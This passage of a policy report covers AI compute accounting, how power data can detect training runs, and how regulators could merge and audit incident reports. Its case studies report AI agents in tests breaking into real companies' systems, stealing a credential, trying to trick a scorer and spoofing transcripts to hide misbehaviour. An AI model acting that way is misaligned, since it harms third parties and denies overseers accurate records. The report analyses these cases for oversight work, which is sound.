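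Under this rule, an incomplete or secret total can create legal duties for other companies. Suppose a firm fine-tunes the model from the worked example with $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If it knows or can estimate the original total of $1.02 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the limit is a third of that, or $3.4 \times 10^{25}$, and the firm is well below it. If it can do neither, the limit is a third of the EU's threshold, or $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, and the firm is well above it.

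California's law is harder to apply when a company builds on another developer's model. Lawfare points out that Airbnb uses Qwen, a family of openly available Chinese models. If the law adds the base model's computing to Airbnb's own, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a Qwen model. If the law doesn't add it, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could build products at or near the frontier on open models and avoid the law altogether. As a compromise, Lawfare proposes counting the computing for both the base model and the fine-tuning, but narrowing the group of companies that the law treats as frontier developers.

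The law's text seems to favour counting only a company's own work, at least in deciding who is a frontier developer. In AGORA's copy, a frontier developer is somebody who "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of computing power to train the model. Under that wording, Airbnb would probably not count as having used the computing power that Qwen's makers paid for. But the law also defines the model by its original training run plus later changes, without specifying whose run that was, so it is unclear whether a company must count another developer's computing power. A company that fine-tunes open models can prepare for either answer by recording which base model it used and the best published estimate of the computing power used to train it.

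### What outsiders can verify

A regulator that receives a total of $9.2 \times 10^{25}$ may want to know whether it is correct. The developer's own records are probably good. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects companies to track their computing meticulously, because chips are expensive and large runs take months to plan. It says the main difficulty is sorting the computing by use, which is consistent with the labelling problems described above.

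Cloud suppliers also have useful records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what they already collect for commercial reasons, including chip-hours, types of chip, how the chips are connected, power and network traffic. Software that used such records, along with readings from inside the machines, recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, most flagged jobs can be false alarms when large runs are rare. If 1,000 jobs include 20 large training runs and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind, it correctly flags 19 of the large runs and wrongly flags 49 other jobs.

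A supplier also sees only its own chips. The supplier that rented out 8,000 chips in the example knows that the job used 9.6 million chip-hours. Without the utilisation, it can say only that the job took between about $0.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP (at 20 per cent) and $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ (at 50 per cent). It does not know that three other jobs went into the same model. None of the four jobs passes $10^{26}$ FLOP alone, so a rule requiring suppliers to report single jobs above that size would produce no reports.

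Researchers who study how countries might verify an agreement on AI have extended the capacity balance to prove that a forbidden run didn't happen. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a developer would give privacy-preserving proof of every job in its data centres, showing that none was part of a forbidden run and that together they used all the capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would have an inspector rerun parts of the declared jobs to check whether they produce the same results, and rates the feasibility of this approach as medium. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds sensors outside the chips, where the developer's software can't alter them. The repeated operations that complicate a company's own estimate also complicate the sensor readings, because a sensor responds to everything the chips do, including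 work that the rules exclude.

Every operation uses energy, so power readings give some information about how much computing a chip has done. Kimpson and colleagues tested how much by measuring Nvidia A100 chips, assuming a perfect meter and an operator who wants to hide computing. They found that the energy for one operation varies a lot with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, so the same reading can correspond to very different amounts of work. In the worst case, power readings alone couldn't rule out hidden computing larger than everything the machine could have done in the declared format. The limit on hidden computing became much tighter when the inspector could also run the declared work again under the same conditions. Even with every restriction they considered, it stayed slightly above the 5 per cent gap in the balance above, so power readings would not establish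 what happened in those 1.8 million hours.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same researchers, had more success with the narrower task of detecting whether a large training run was happening, without estimating its size. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The method tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it found nearly all undisguised runs and raised few false alarms. Operators could disguise a run, but the most effective way made training much less efficient, and a day of readings still exposed most such runs.

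All of that evidence comes from simulated power data. The method also detects a rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle would trigger it. It would have limited use in the worked example. It might reveal the main run, which nobody was hiding, but generating synthetic data has no such shared rhythm, at least if it resembles customers' ordinary use of a model. Whether the model passes the American threshold depends on how that synthetic data job is treated.

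No outside method, such as checking a meter or an invoice, can show which model a job contributed to, whether the team kept the resulting data, or whether an experiment only informed the researchers. To find out, a regulator needs the developer's files and somebody to explain them. This is a problem mainly for the EU's guidelines, which depend on such facts more than the American definitions do. Their exclusions are sensible in principle, because research that leads nowhere doesn't make a model more dangerous. But under each exclusion, a job can be left out of the total without outsiders being able to tell.

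A cruder rule that counted every job in the chain of weights and data, whatever its purpose, would overstate some totals but be far easier to audit. California could consider such a rule when its Department of Technology makes its annual recommendation on whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The law requires the department to prefer definitions that people outside the company can verify. Only the legislature can adopt the changes the department recommends. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

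## Combining and checking reports from several laboratories

A regulator that receives reports from several AI developers will want to add them together. The total can be wrong even if every report is complete under its developer's rules, because developers use different definitions and sometimes report the same event twice. A developer and its contractor may also each assume the other will report an event. Even a correct total of 40 incidents is hard to interpret without knowing whether the developers ran a thousand tests or a billion. In 2026, one small contractor's tests raised all these problems.

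### Irregular's tests

Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv with roughly 45 employees, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks before developers release them. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* reports that in a typical test, Irregular tells a model that it is in a safe environment, often one without internet access, and gives it a target to attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the company usually runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, with two or three days to do so. In some of these tests, the machines had internet access by mistake, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems.

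| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | A Claude model breaks into a third party's system |
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's three other incidents |
| May | Google's Gemini model breaks into three companies' systems |
| 24 July | Anthropic finds its first three incidents in old transcripts |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| Late July | Irregular notifies the other developers (OpenAI on 29 July) |
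| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 5 August | Meta confirms an incident after a press report |
| 7 August | Irregular declines to say whether other clients were affected |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents after a press report |

The Information, an American news outlet, made Meta's incident public. A Meta spokesperson then confirmed it and promised a full retrospective, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). Two days later, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) described asking Irregular whether the problem had affected anyone besides the three developers already known. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing but did not answer the question. Google had known about its own incidents since the end of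 July.

Later in August, Irregular published its findings in a post that said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not commented. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, named only three developers in its article on the post and noted that Irregular still hadn't given a total. Readers of the post at the time would reasonably have counted three affected developers. Irregular may not have considered Google a relevant customer because Google didn't plan to disclose anything, or its contract may have prevented it from hinting at a fourth client.

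Google's confirmation came 50 days after Anthropic's account. During that time, a regulator relying on public statements would have had an incomplete list. Asking the three known developers might not have completed it, because they may not have known about Google either.

### Similar behaviour, opposite decisions

Google said its incidents didn't warrant disclosure. According to The Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, the company reasoned that Gemini did no damage and stopped each time it recognised a real company's systems. Google compared this to a bug bounty programme, in which companies reward outsiders for finding flaws. It had informed the three companies and federal authorities, but not the public.

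Anthropic had already published a similar case, one of its three July incidents, in which an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the company was real. A regulator that counts public disclosures up to mid-September would therefore record one event from Anthropic and none from Google for much the same behaviour.

Google's reasoning is a poor reason to leave the events out of a shared count, because Gemini guessed a password and entered a company's system before it stopped, and the same fault had affected three of Google's competitors. Google also didn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check that there was no damage. The reasoning is a fair argument against a press release, since the victims knew and the model eventually stopped.

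A common definition would help only if people applied it consistently. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* explains that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event that leads to harm and a hazard as one that plausibly could. The OECD's public incident monitor has an entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), that classifies Anthropic's breaches as an incident because it treats the unauthorised access as harm to property. By that reading, Google's breaches would be incidents too.

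The same entry shows the limits of compiling a register from the news. It is dated 1 September, although the breaches happened months earlier, so a count by month would put them in the wrong quarter. It combines breaches at three organisations and omits the January incident. AI software wrote the summary and chose the classification.

### One issue, or twelve runs

Irregular says the developers' disclosures all describe one underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". Constantin (2026) largely accepts this in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. She argues that four laboratories losing control of four models would show something about what models can do, whereas one misconfigured test environment is a problem of managing suppliers.

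That is right about the cause, but the published accounts disagree about the number of scenarios and the dates. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, in which the name it had invented for a company belonged to a real website. Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents came from a different scenario, though all three involved an open internet connection. One involved that company name, in another the model published a malicious software package, and in the third it scanned about 9,000 addresses until it found a way in. Constantin dates all the incidents to May, while Anthropic gives dates in January and April.

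The number of affected organisations is also uncertain, because different developers may have counted the same one. Anthropic's four incidents affected four organisations, if none appears twice. OpenAI (2026) reported one, Meta one and Google three, which makes nine. But OpenAI's model also attacked a website with the same name as the invented company, as did Gemini in one run, and Irregular says that models from several customers attacked the same domain. If all four developers counted the owner of that domain, the total is six, and it could be lower if other victims overlap.

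In total, there was one main fault, four developers, between six and nine organisations (assuming no other overlaps), and at least 12 runs: seven at Anthropic, three at Google, and one or more each at OpenAI and Meta. A regulator would need the victims' names to produce this count. The developers have mostly kept those names from the public, but the regulator could ask for them in confidence. Without them, it would have to either add up the developers' figures or accept the contractor's claim that everything was one issue.

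### What notice clauses would have changed

A notice clause in a contract obliges one party to tell the other about an incident within a set time. Such a clause couldn't have helped before July, because neither Irregular nor its clients had noticed the break-ins. Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, so a 24-hour clause would have saved only a day.

A 24-hour notification clause would have made more difference at the UK AI Security Institute. Its staff discovered on 28 July that models had gone beyond the limits of a test, and contained the activity within about an hour. They told OpenAI on 3 August, five days later than the clause would have required. The institute presumably spent the time working out what had happened, but it could have sent a brief first notice. OpenAI has since promised to set up clearer notification and escalation processes with its outside testers.

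Shortening the longest delay, from late July to 18 September, would have taken a different kind of clause, one that permitted or required Irregular to tell a regulator how many clients the fault had affected. Telling Google faster would have achieved nothing, because Google already knew. The American state laws bind only frontier developers, so a contractor that knows about incidents at four of them doesn't have to file a report, and its confidentiality terms may forbid it from doing so.

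The contract should also settle who informs the victim. If one company really was the target in several developers' tests, it could receive a separate notice from each and think it had suffered several unrelated attacks. If each developer left the notice to Irregular, and Irregular left it to them, the company would not be told.

### How drug companies match their records

Drug companies often sell one another's products or hire contractors to run their trials, so reports of side effects reach several firms. A patient in Spain may report a reaction to the local distributor, while the licence holder is in Germany. The firms sign a safety agreement that specifies who keeps the main database, who files with which authority and how quickly each must pass on a case.

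The agreement usually also requires reconciliation. At regular intervals, often monthly, each firm sends the other a list of its cases for the shared product. Staff compare the case numbers, dates of receipt and seriousness. They resend missing cases, record a reason for every other difference, and keep the result for inspectors. Each case keeps the same identification number when it passes between firms, so the authorities can recognise a report they have already received.

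Under European rules, the time limit for reporting a serious case starts when the minimum facts reach anybody working for the company, including a contractor. A slow contractor therefore leaves the company less time to report, which gives the company a strong reason to insist on prompt notice. If AI law had the same rule, OpenAI's time limit for the UK tests would have started on 28 July, six days before the institute's call.

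An AI developer and its contractor could copy most of this procedure:

1. They give every run one number, which both keep in their records.
2. Each month, the contractor lists all the runs it made, with the model, times, network settings and any suspected events. The developer prepares the same list from its own records.
3. Software compares the lists and reports runs or events that appear on only one of them.
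4. A named person explains each difference within a fixed time.
5. Both sides sign the result, even if there were no events.

The lists must include every run, because if the contractor sends only the incidents it has already reported, the two lists will match and won't show what is missing. Irregular supplied the test behind Anthropic's January incident, so a full list from Irregular could have shown in July that Anthropic's search had left out a set of transcripts.

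Reconciliation can't find an event that neither side recognised, so matching the lists would have left these incidents undiscovered until somebody read the transcripts.

### An invented match

Suppose three laboratories use the same contractor. Laboratory A reports four events to the regulator, B reports three and C reports two. A and B both report one of the events, in which B's model used an access key that A's model had left exposed, so the nine entries describe eight events. In the UK institute's tests, an OpenAI model similarly reused a key that another laboratory's agent had left in public view.

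The contractor's own log has nine events. The regulator compares the two lists and finds that seven events are on both.

| | In the contractor's log | Not in the log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed by a laboratory | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Not filed | 2 | Unknown | |
| Total | 9 | | At least 10 |

There are $8 + 9 - 7 = 10$ distinct events, and three of them need explaining. C filed one that isn't in the log, because C had run the contractor's test on its own machines. Nobody made a mistake, but the regulator should ask how many other runs took place on those machines. A left out another event because its model stopped by itself and did no damage. This is Google's argument, so the regulator has to apply its own definition. The third event went unfiled because the contractor had sent B a message and assumed B would file, while B assumed the contractor had already filed.

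Each laboratory's report looked complete before the reports were matched. Together they contained eight of the ten events. Capture-recapture puts the total at $8 \times 9 / 7 \approx 10.3$, which suggests that almost nothing is missing from both lists. However, the laboratories probably heard about most of their events from the contractor, so the lists are far from independent.

### What outsiders' records add

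Agents also leave traces on other people's servers, which may show events that neither a developer nor a contractor has reported. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, studied the records of urlquery.net, a public service for checking web addresses. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid's summary of the findings, agents that couldn't get data from a public source in the normal way began probing the source's website for weaknesses on three occasions between 25 May and 21 June. The targets were a university's digital library, an American data site and Australia's health statistics agency, and none of the attempts succeeded.

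Transluce found the same pattern as early as 6 March, 67 days before OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face case begins on 12 May. This is the earliest known activity of this kind, but its date is more certain than the identity of the developer. Transluce linked two of the three later cases to OpenAI's agents through shared targets, methods and timing, and the March activity resembles them. A regulator should record such a case with the developer marked as unconfirmed and ask each developer to search its logs for that day, because if the regulator waits for certainty, nobody may ever search them.

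Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, added details about an incident that OpenAI had already disclosed. OpenAI reported that agents stole a Hugging Face user's credential to open a biology-related file. According to Mint, an Indian newspaper that drew on Reuters' reporting, Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that agents had taken over two user accounts and used them from 13 May to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and other researchers thought this looked like an attempt to find a way in, but they saw no evidence that it succeeded.

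OpenAI replied that its report had disclosed the event of 13 May, and that it had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller found. Both sides may be right. If the theft and the probing were one event, OpenAI's report included it but understated its extent, so the report was inaccurate rather than incomplete. If they were separate events, the report omitted one of them. A regulator whose register held only a date and a target would have marked the researcher's finding as a duplicate and learned nothing from it. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers found evidence that the probing was part of the July attack.

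RubyGems, a public store of software packages, is a clearer case of omission. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised its AI was responsible for malicious activity there only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found it. Reconciling OpenAI's records with those of its contractors would not have revealed the incident.

A victim's records usually show what happened on its machines, but not who did it or why. When Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July, it didn't know which model had carried out the attack. Its security software had linked the early signals to a single attack but failed to mark the alert as serious enough to call the staff on duty. OpenAI, which had the agents' transcripts, later said the two companies were investigating the attack together.

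Even with both sets of records, the investigators disagree about the agents' purpose. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to copy the test's solutions. METR, the independent evaluator, found that they were mostly curious about how the scorer worked and hoped to trick it. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the right answer but believed that the scorer also required a particular method. Anthropic described its own incidents in July as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing they were in a simulation. Nobody's view of which model had acted changed in any of these cases. A shared register should therefore record which model acted and why in separate fields, with a confidence rating for each, as Lemieux and Abouzeid do.

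### The UK institute's denominator

The UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents and found that this was the only one reported with the total number of runs.

With so few runs, the rate of 8 per cent has a 95 per cent range of about 4.5 to 14 per cent. The institute's breakdown by model attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 43 runs, and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in 35 runs. Sol's two actions must have come from one or two runs, which leaves eight or nine runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped. That is about a fifth of Mythos 5's runs, compared with 3 to 6 per cent of Sol's. The gap suggests a difference between the models, but one or two more incidents in Sol's runs would have narrowed it considerably.

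Comparing the number of actions would exaggerate the difference, because several actions can belong to one attempt. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers said the 19 actions were tied to "a few connected behaviors" rather than being 19 separate cases. The rates also apply only to the conditions of the test. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and some of the instructions contained errors.

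Irregular said that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but it didn't define "advanced" or say how many of these simulations it ran. If the rate covers the 12 or more known runs, Irregular must have run over 120,000 such simulations, which is plausible for a company that runs thousands before each release. Without the actual number, a regulator can't tell whether other cases remain undisclosed. The press report of tens of thousands of incidents gives a total but no rate.

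Comparing or pooling raw counts can mislead when developers do very different amounts of testing. Suppose one developer reports 12 events in a million runs and another reports three in 10,000. The first has four times as many events, but the second's rate is 25 times higher. Adding them gives 15 events in 1.01 million runs, or about 15 per million, which is close to the first developer's rate and hides the second's. A regulator should publish each developer's rate separately. It should also separate cyber tests, ordinary training and customer use, because a run with internet access and instructions to attack something isn't comparable to one that summarises a document.

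### Common formats and channels

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) illustrates how much work it takes to merge reports. By September 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database had linked its 2,813 reports to 547 incidents, about five reports per incident. A second public collection, AIAAIC, had more than 1,100 entries, but researchers couldn't easily combine the two because AIAAIC used different categories of harm and recorded different details.

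A common format has to specify what counts as one entry. Lemieux and Abouzeid's scheme is a reasonable start. It defines an incident as one documented departure from a rule by one agent or one coordinated group. Single actions and repeated episodes are part of the incident, and related incidents share a label for the larger case. Under this scheme, the attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents counts as one incident, and Anthropic's four cases count as four incidents with a common label.

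There are several places where developers' reports could come together:

| Channel | What it would contain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OECD format and monitor | Public reports from many countries | Depends largely on the press |
| Sharing among developers | Early warnings, including about a shared contractor | Voluntary, and closed to outsiders |
| California's annual summary | Reports filed under SB 53, anonymised and combined | One state with a narrow definition |
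| Central federal body | Mandatory, voluntary and public reports | Would probably need a new law |

Sharing among developers is the fastest option. A warning that Irregular's machines could reach the internet would have been useful to its other clients the same day, whether or not anyone had decided the event was reportable. But the public wouldn't have learned about Google's case this way, and companies with the same problem may all want to keep it quiet.

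From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The office can match duplicates in its own files, but outsiders can't do this from an anonymised summary. If New York reported five incidents and California four, nobody outside the two offices could tell whether there had been five or nine. The summary might also leave out Irregular's tests, since break-ins without deception or serious harm probably don't qualify under the state laws.

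A federal body could avoid the duplication between states. Dixon and Frase propose that one authority set minimum requirements, which other agencies could extend for their own fields, and that an independent board investigate serious cases. They want a single system for companies' mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. The events of 2026 support this, because a system limited to mandatory reports would have excluded Transluce's and Wiedermann-Moeller's findings. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, so a federal system wouldn't necessarily add another form.

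### Confidentiality, liability and competition

Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold transcripts, which can contain victims' passwords and details of unrepaired flaws. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the affected organisations. Irregular recommends that companies agree in advance on a framework for sharing such evidence. But a regulator can match events using only the run number, the time, the model, the affected system and the contractor. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* similarly separates what a report should contain from what developers should keep for investigators who ask.

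Removing companies' names offers less protection than it seems. Only a handful of developers make the largest models, and they share a few contractors, so a journalist could often identify the company from the date and type of test. To prevent this, an office has to publish broader categories, which makes its figures less useful. It is better to keep full entries inside the office and give vetted auditors access to them.

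Companies also worry that a report could become evidence against them. Breaking into a computer without permission can be a crime, and Martin got no answer from Irregular or the three developers when he asked about possible lawsuits and contact with the police. A company facing these risks will want its lawyers to approve every sentence, which delays the warning to others. In aviation, NASA reduces this problem by collecting voluntary safety reports and removing the names, and it doesn't regulate airlines. Wei and Heim compare regulators with other agencies that could receive AI reports for similar reasons. A law could also stop courts from treating a company's first notice as an admission of fault, while still letting victims sue over the facts. Full immunity would go too far, because victims would lose their claims and the company should have filed the report anyway.

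Competition law limits what rivals may tell one another. Incident reports sometimes reveal an unreleased model's abilities and launch date, and either could help rivals coordinate. The warning about the contractor Irregular didn't require either detail, so developers could have shared the name of the test, the fault and the dates with little risk. But a joint decision to stop hiring the company might have looked like a boycott. If each developer reports to a regulator, which then warns the others, rivals don't have to exchange anything directly, and each can decide for itself whether to keep the contractor.

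## Sign-off, independent audit and correction of filed reports

When a regulator finds an event that a developer left out of a report, it will ask who signed the report and what they knew. The signatories may never have seen a transcript, and probably relied on summaries of other summaries. A review before filing works better if each person signs only for what they could check.

### The review before filing

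The head of each unit certifies its return. It is better to write "We searched these records for these dates, we know of no other suspected event, and we left out the 11 listed here for the reasons given" than "This return is complete", because nobody can know that a return is complete, and an auditor can later test each part of the longer statement.

Somebody outside the unit then challenges the decisions to exclude events. Suppose the register has 120 suspected events and the units have classified 22 as qualifying. A reviewer who reads only those 22 can correct or remove entries but can't add any, so the reviewer needs to read the other 98. If there is time for only 40 of them, chosen at random, and four qualify, about six of the remaining 58 probably do too, so somebody should also read the rest. The best questions are factual. If a unit claims a server was part of the test, the reviewer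 should ask who owned it and check the network settings.

A small committee decides the cases on which the unit and the reviewer disagree. It needs a security engineer, somebody who understands the evaluation, a lawyer, and at least one person whose work doesn't depend on the model's launch date. For each case it records the facts, the criterion it applied, the decision and any dissent. A tie should count as a decision to report, because an unnecessary notice takes only an hour to write. If a 72-hour deadline is close, the company can file a first notice before the committee decides. The committee should keep the facts in a separate document from the legal advice, because companies usually withhold legal advice from auditors.

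An executive signs last, after reading the exclusions, the dissents and the names of units that never replied, because the draft report contains only the events that everybody agreed to include. The executive could also phone two or three people who work well below the unit heads and ask what worried them that quarter.

### What the signatories didn't know

A case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American public companies, shows how executives can sign off on a report without knowing what their own staff have found. In May 2019 a journalist told First American, a title insurance company, that its website exposed more than 800 million images of documents, some with social security numbers. The company issued a press statement that evening and filed a report with the SEC four days later. The executives responsible for these statements didn't know that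 the company's security staff had found the flaw months earlier and hadn't fixed it on the schedule that company policy required. First American settled in 2021 for $487,616 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Blackbaud, which sells software to charities, announced in July 2020 that a ransomware attacker had not obtained donors' bank details or social security numbers. Within days its technical and customer-relations staff learned that the attacker had taken some of both. They didn't tell the managers responsible for disclosure, and the company had no procedure requiring them to. In August it filed a quarterly report that described the theft of such data as a hypothetical risk. It corrected the record at the end of September, and in 2023 it agreed to pay $3 million without admitting or denying the findings.

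The SEC's case against First American was about the company's procedures for getting information to the people who wrote its public statements. The case is a useful model for AI reporting because a regulator can examine such procedures before any information goes missing. The agents' message board exposed a similar gap at OpenAI.

The model has limits. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers. SolarWinds had a procedure for rating and escalating incidents, but its staff rated two incidents too low. The judge held that such mistakes don't by themselves prove that the procedure was defective. An AI developer that kept a sensible register but misclassified one break-in could make the same argument.

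It isn't clear that certification makes reports more complete. Since 2002 the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies have had to certify their reports and these procedures, but that didn't prevent the failures at First American and Blackbaud. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) studied companies that had restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had acknowledged the weakness while the accounts were wrong. The study could examine only companies where the controls had failed, so it left out any that avoided a restatement because a finance chief's questions brought a missing item to light before filing.

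A developer should probably expect little from a signature alone. A well-known 2012 paper by Shu and colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top than at the bottom, but the original team failed to reproduce the result in 2020. The journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found evidence of fabricated data in one of its experiments. Certification is more likely to help when the signatory must ask specific questions before signing and knows that an auditor may ask them again.

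### Starting from the raw records

Auditors can check a report by vouching, which means looking for the evidence behind each entry, or by tracing, which means starting from the evidence and looking for the matching entry. Vouching can find false or inaccurate entries but not omissions. If 30 events qualified and the report accurately describes 20 of them, an auditor who checks all 20 this way will find support for each one and miss the other ten. An audit for omissions has to start from records that exist whether or not anybody reported the event.

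The auditor chooses sources that the reporting team didn't prepare, such as the job scheduler, bug tickets, emergency password changes, a contractor's list of runs, and complaints from outside server owners. The auditor then picks records from these sources and uses the written criteria to decide which show qualifying events, without looking at the company's own decision. Next, the auditor follows each event through the unit's ticket, the return and the register to the final report. If an event disappears along the way, the auditor notes the last place it appeared, because that step needs repair.

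Suppose the auditor traces 60 qualifying events and finds 54 of them in the report. Completeness for events of that kind is then about 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 80 to 95 per cent. A random sample of runs would rarely contain 60 such events, so the auditor starts with tickets and complaints, where they are more common. Starting there makes the estimate too high, because somebody had already noticed most of those events. The search of ordinary transcripts needs its own test, using the sampling methods and planted cases already described.

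What an audit finds depends on which records it starts from, as a gap at Anthropic shows. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's filters against help with biological weapons did not run for eleven months, until April 2026, on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging of flagged messages. An auditor who started from the filters' alerts would therefore have found no sign of a problem, because only the raw transcripts could show what people had asked.

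Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This was a sound way to investigate after the fact. The company also sensibly concluded from the episode that other, similar problems had become more likely.

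Raw records can be wrong too. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined in that case were spoofed. An auditor should therefore check important transcripts against something the model couldn't write to, such as network logs kept on a separate system. According to METR's *Updates*, METR argued in October that developers should protect such monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

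For computing power, the auditor traces a supplier's invoice or a group of chips to the compute ledger, and from there to a model's total. The auditor uses the capacity balance to decide which hours to start with.

### METR at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR's staff spent only six days at OpenAI, without payment, investigating the Hugging Face attack. They reconstructed how about 1,200 agents had communicated and why some 700 had joined the attack, and published their findings on 26 August.

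The natural criticism is that such a short investigation, centred on one known attack, can't establish what else happened. OpenAI discovered its agents' access to the New South Wales website a month after METR's report, and METR could have missed it even if it had done its work perfectly. The report was not meant to be an audit of OpenAI's incidents.

The agreement with Anthropic is wider. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts from outside the period of its four incidents and has let its employees share confidential information with the investigators. The work was initially to last eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed. An audit for omissions needs access to transcripts from other periods, particularly since the January incident surfaced only when staff were collecting transcripts for METR.

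METR doesn't seem to have published a result yet. As of 23 November 2026, its list of updates included no report on the four incidents, but this isn't conclusive because the list omits some of METR's published work. METR published a large study of Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the study is separate from the investigation of the break-ins.

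METR's other reviews of Anthropic show how much a review depends on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers with only that document can judge its argument but cannot find incidents its writers left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions.

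For the November study, METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published report, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Such a table is worth copying in an incident audit, because it lets readers at least see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

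Since October, six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems much like that of Anthropic's own risk teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Three things stay off limits, and each would matter to an audit for omissions:

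- Without customer data, METR can't trace harm in ordinary use, such as a wrong dose at a hospital.
- Without legally privileged information, it may not see why a committee left an event out.
- Without the model's architecture, it probably can't estimate training compute from the number of parameters, which leaves the estimate from chips and hours.

Independence is harder to secure. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Developers also choose their own reviewers. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill might soften its criticism to be invited back.

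METR's record is fairly reassuring about whether an outside reviewer will criticise a company it works with. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic kept working with METR after the first review. A less secure evaluator or a less tolerant company might behave differently.

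A favourable finding does not guarantee that a report lists every incident. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) called the evidence "reasonably complete", meaning that there were few areas where a little more information could have changed METR's opinion. That is a sensible test for an argument about risk, but a list of incidents could pass it with a third of the incidents missing, if the missing ones were all of a kind the reviewers already knew about. METR also used a better tool for finding omissions, an assurance checklist on which Anthropic had to confirm the assumptions that METR's assessment relied on. The checklist aside, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

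### Claude's review of the risk report

Before publishing its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. It asked the model whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes.

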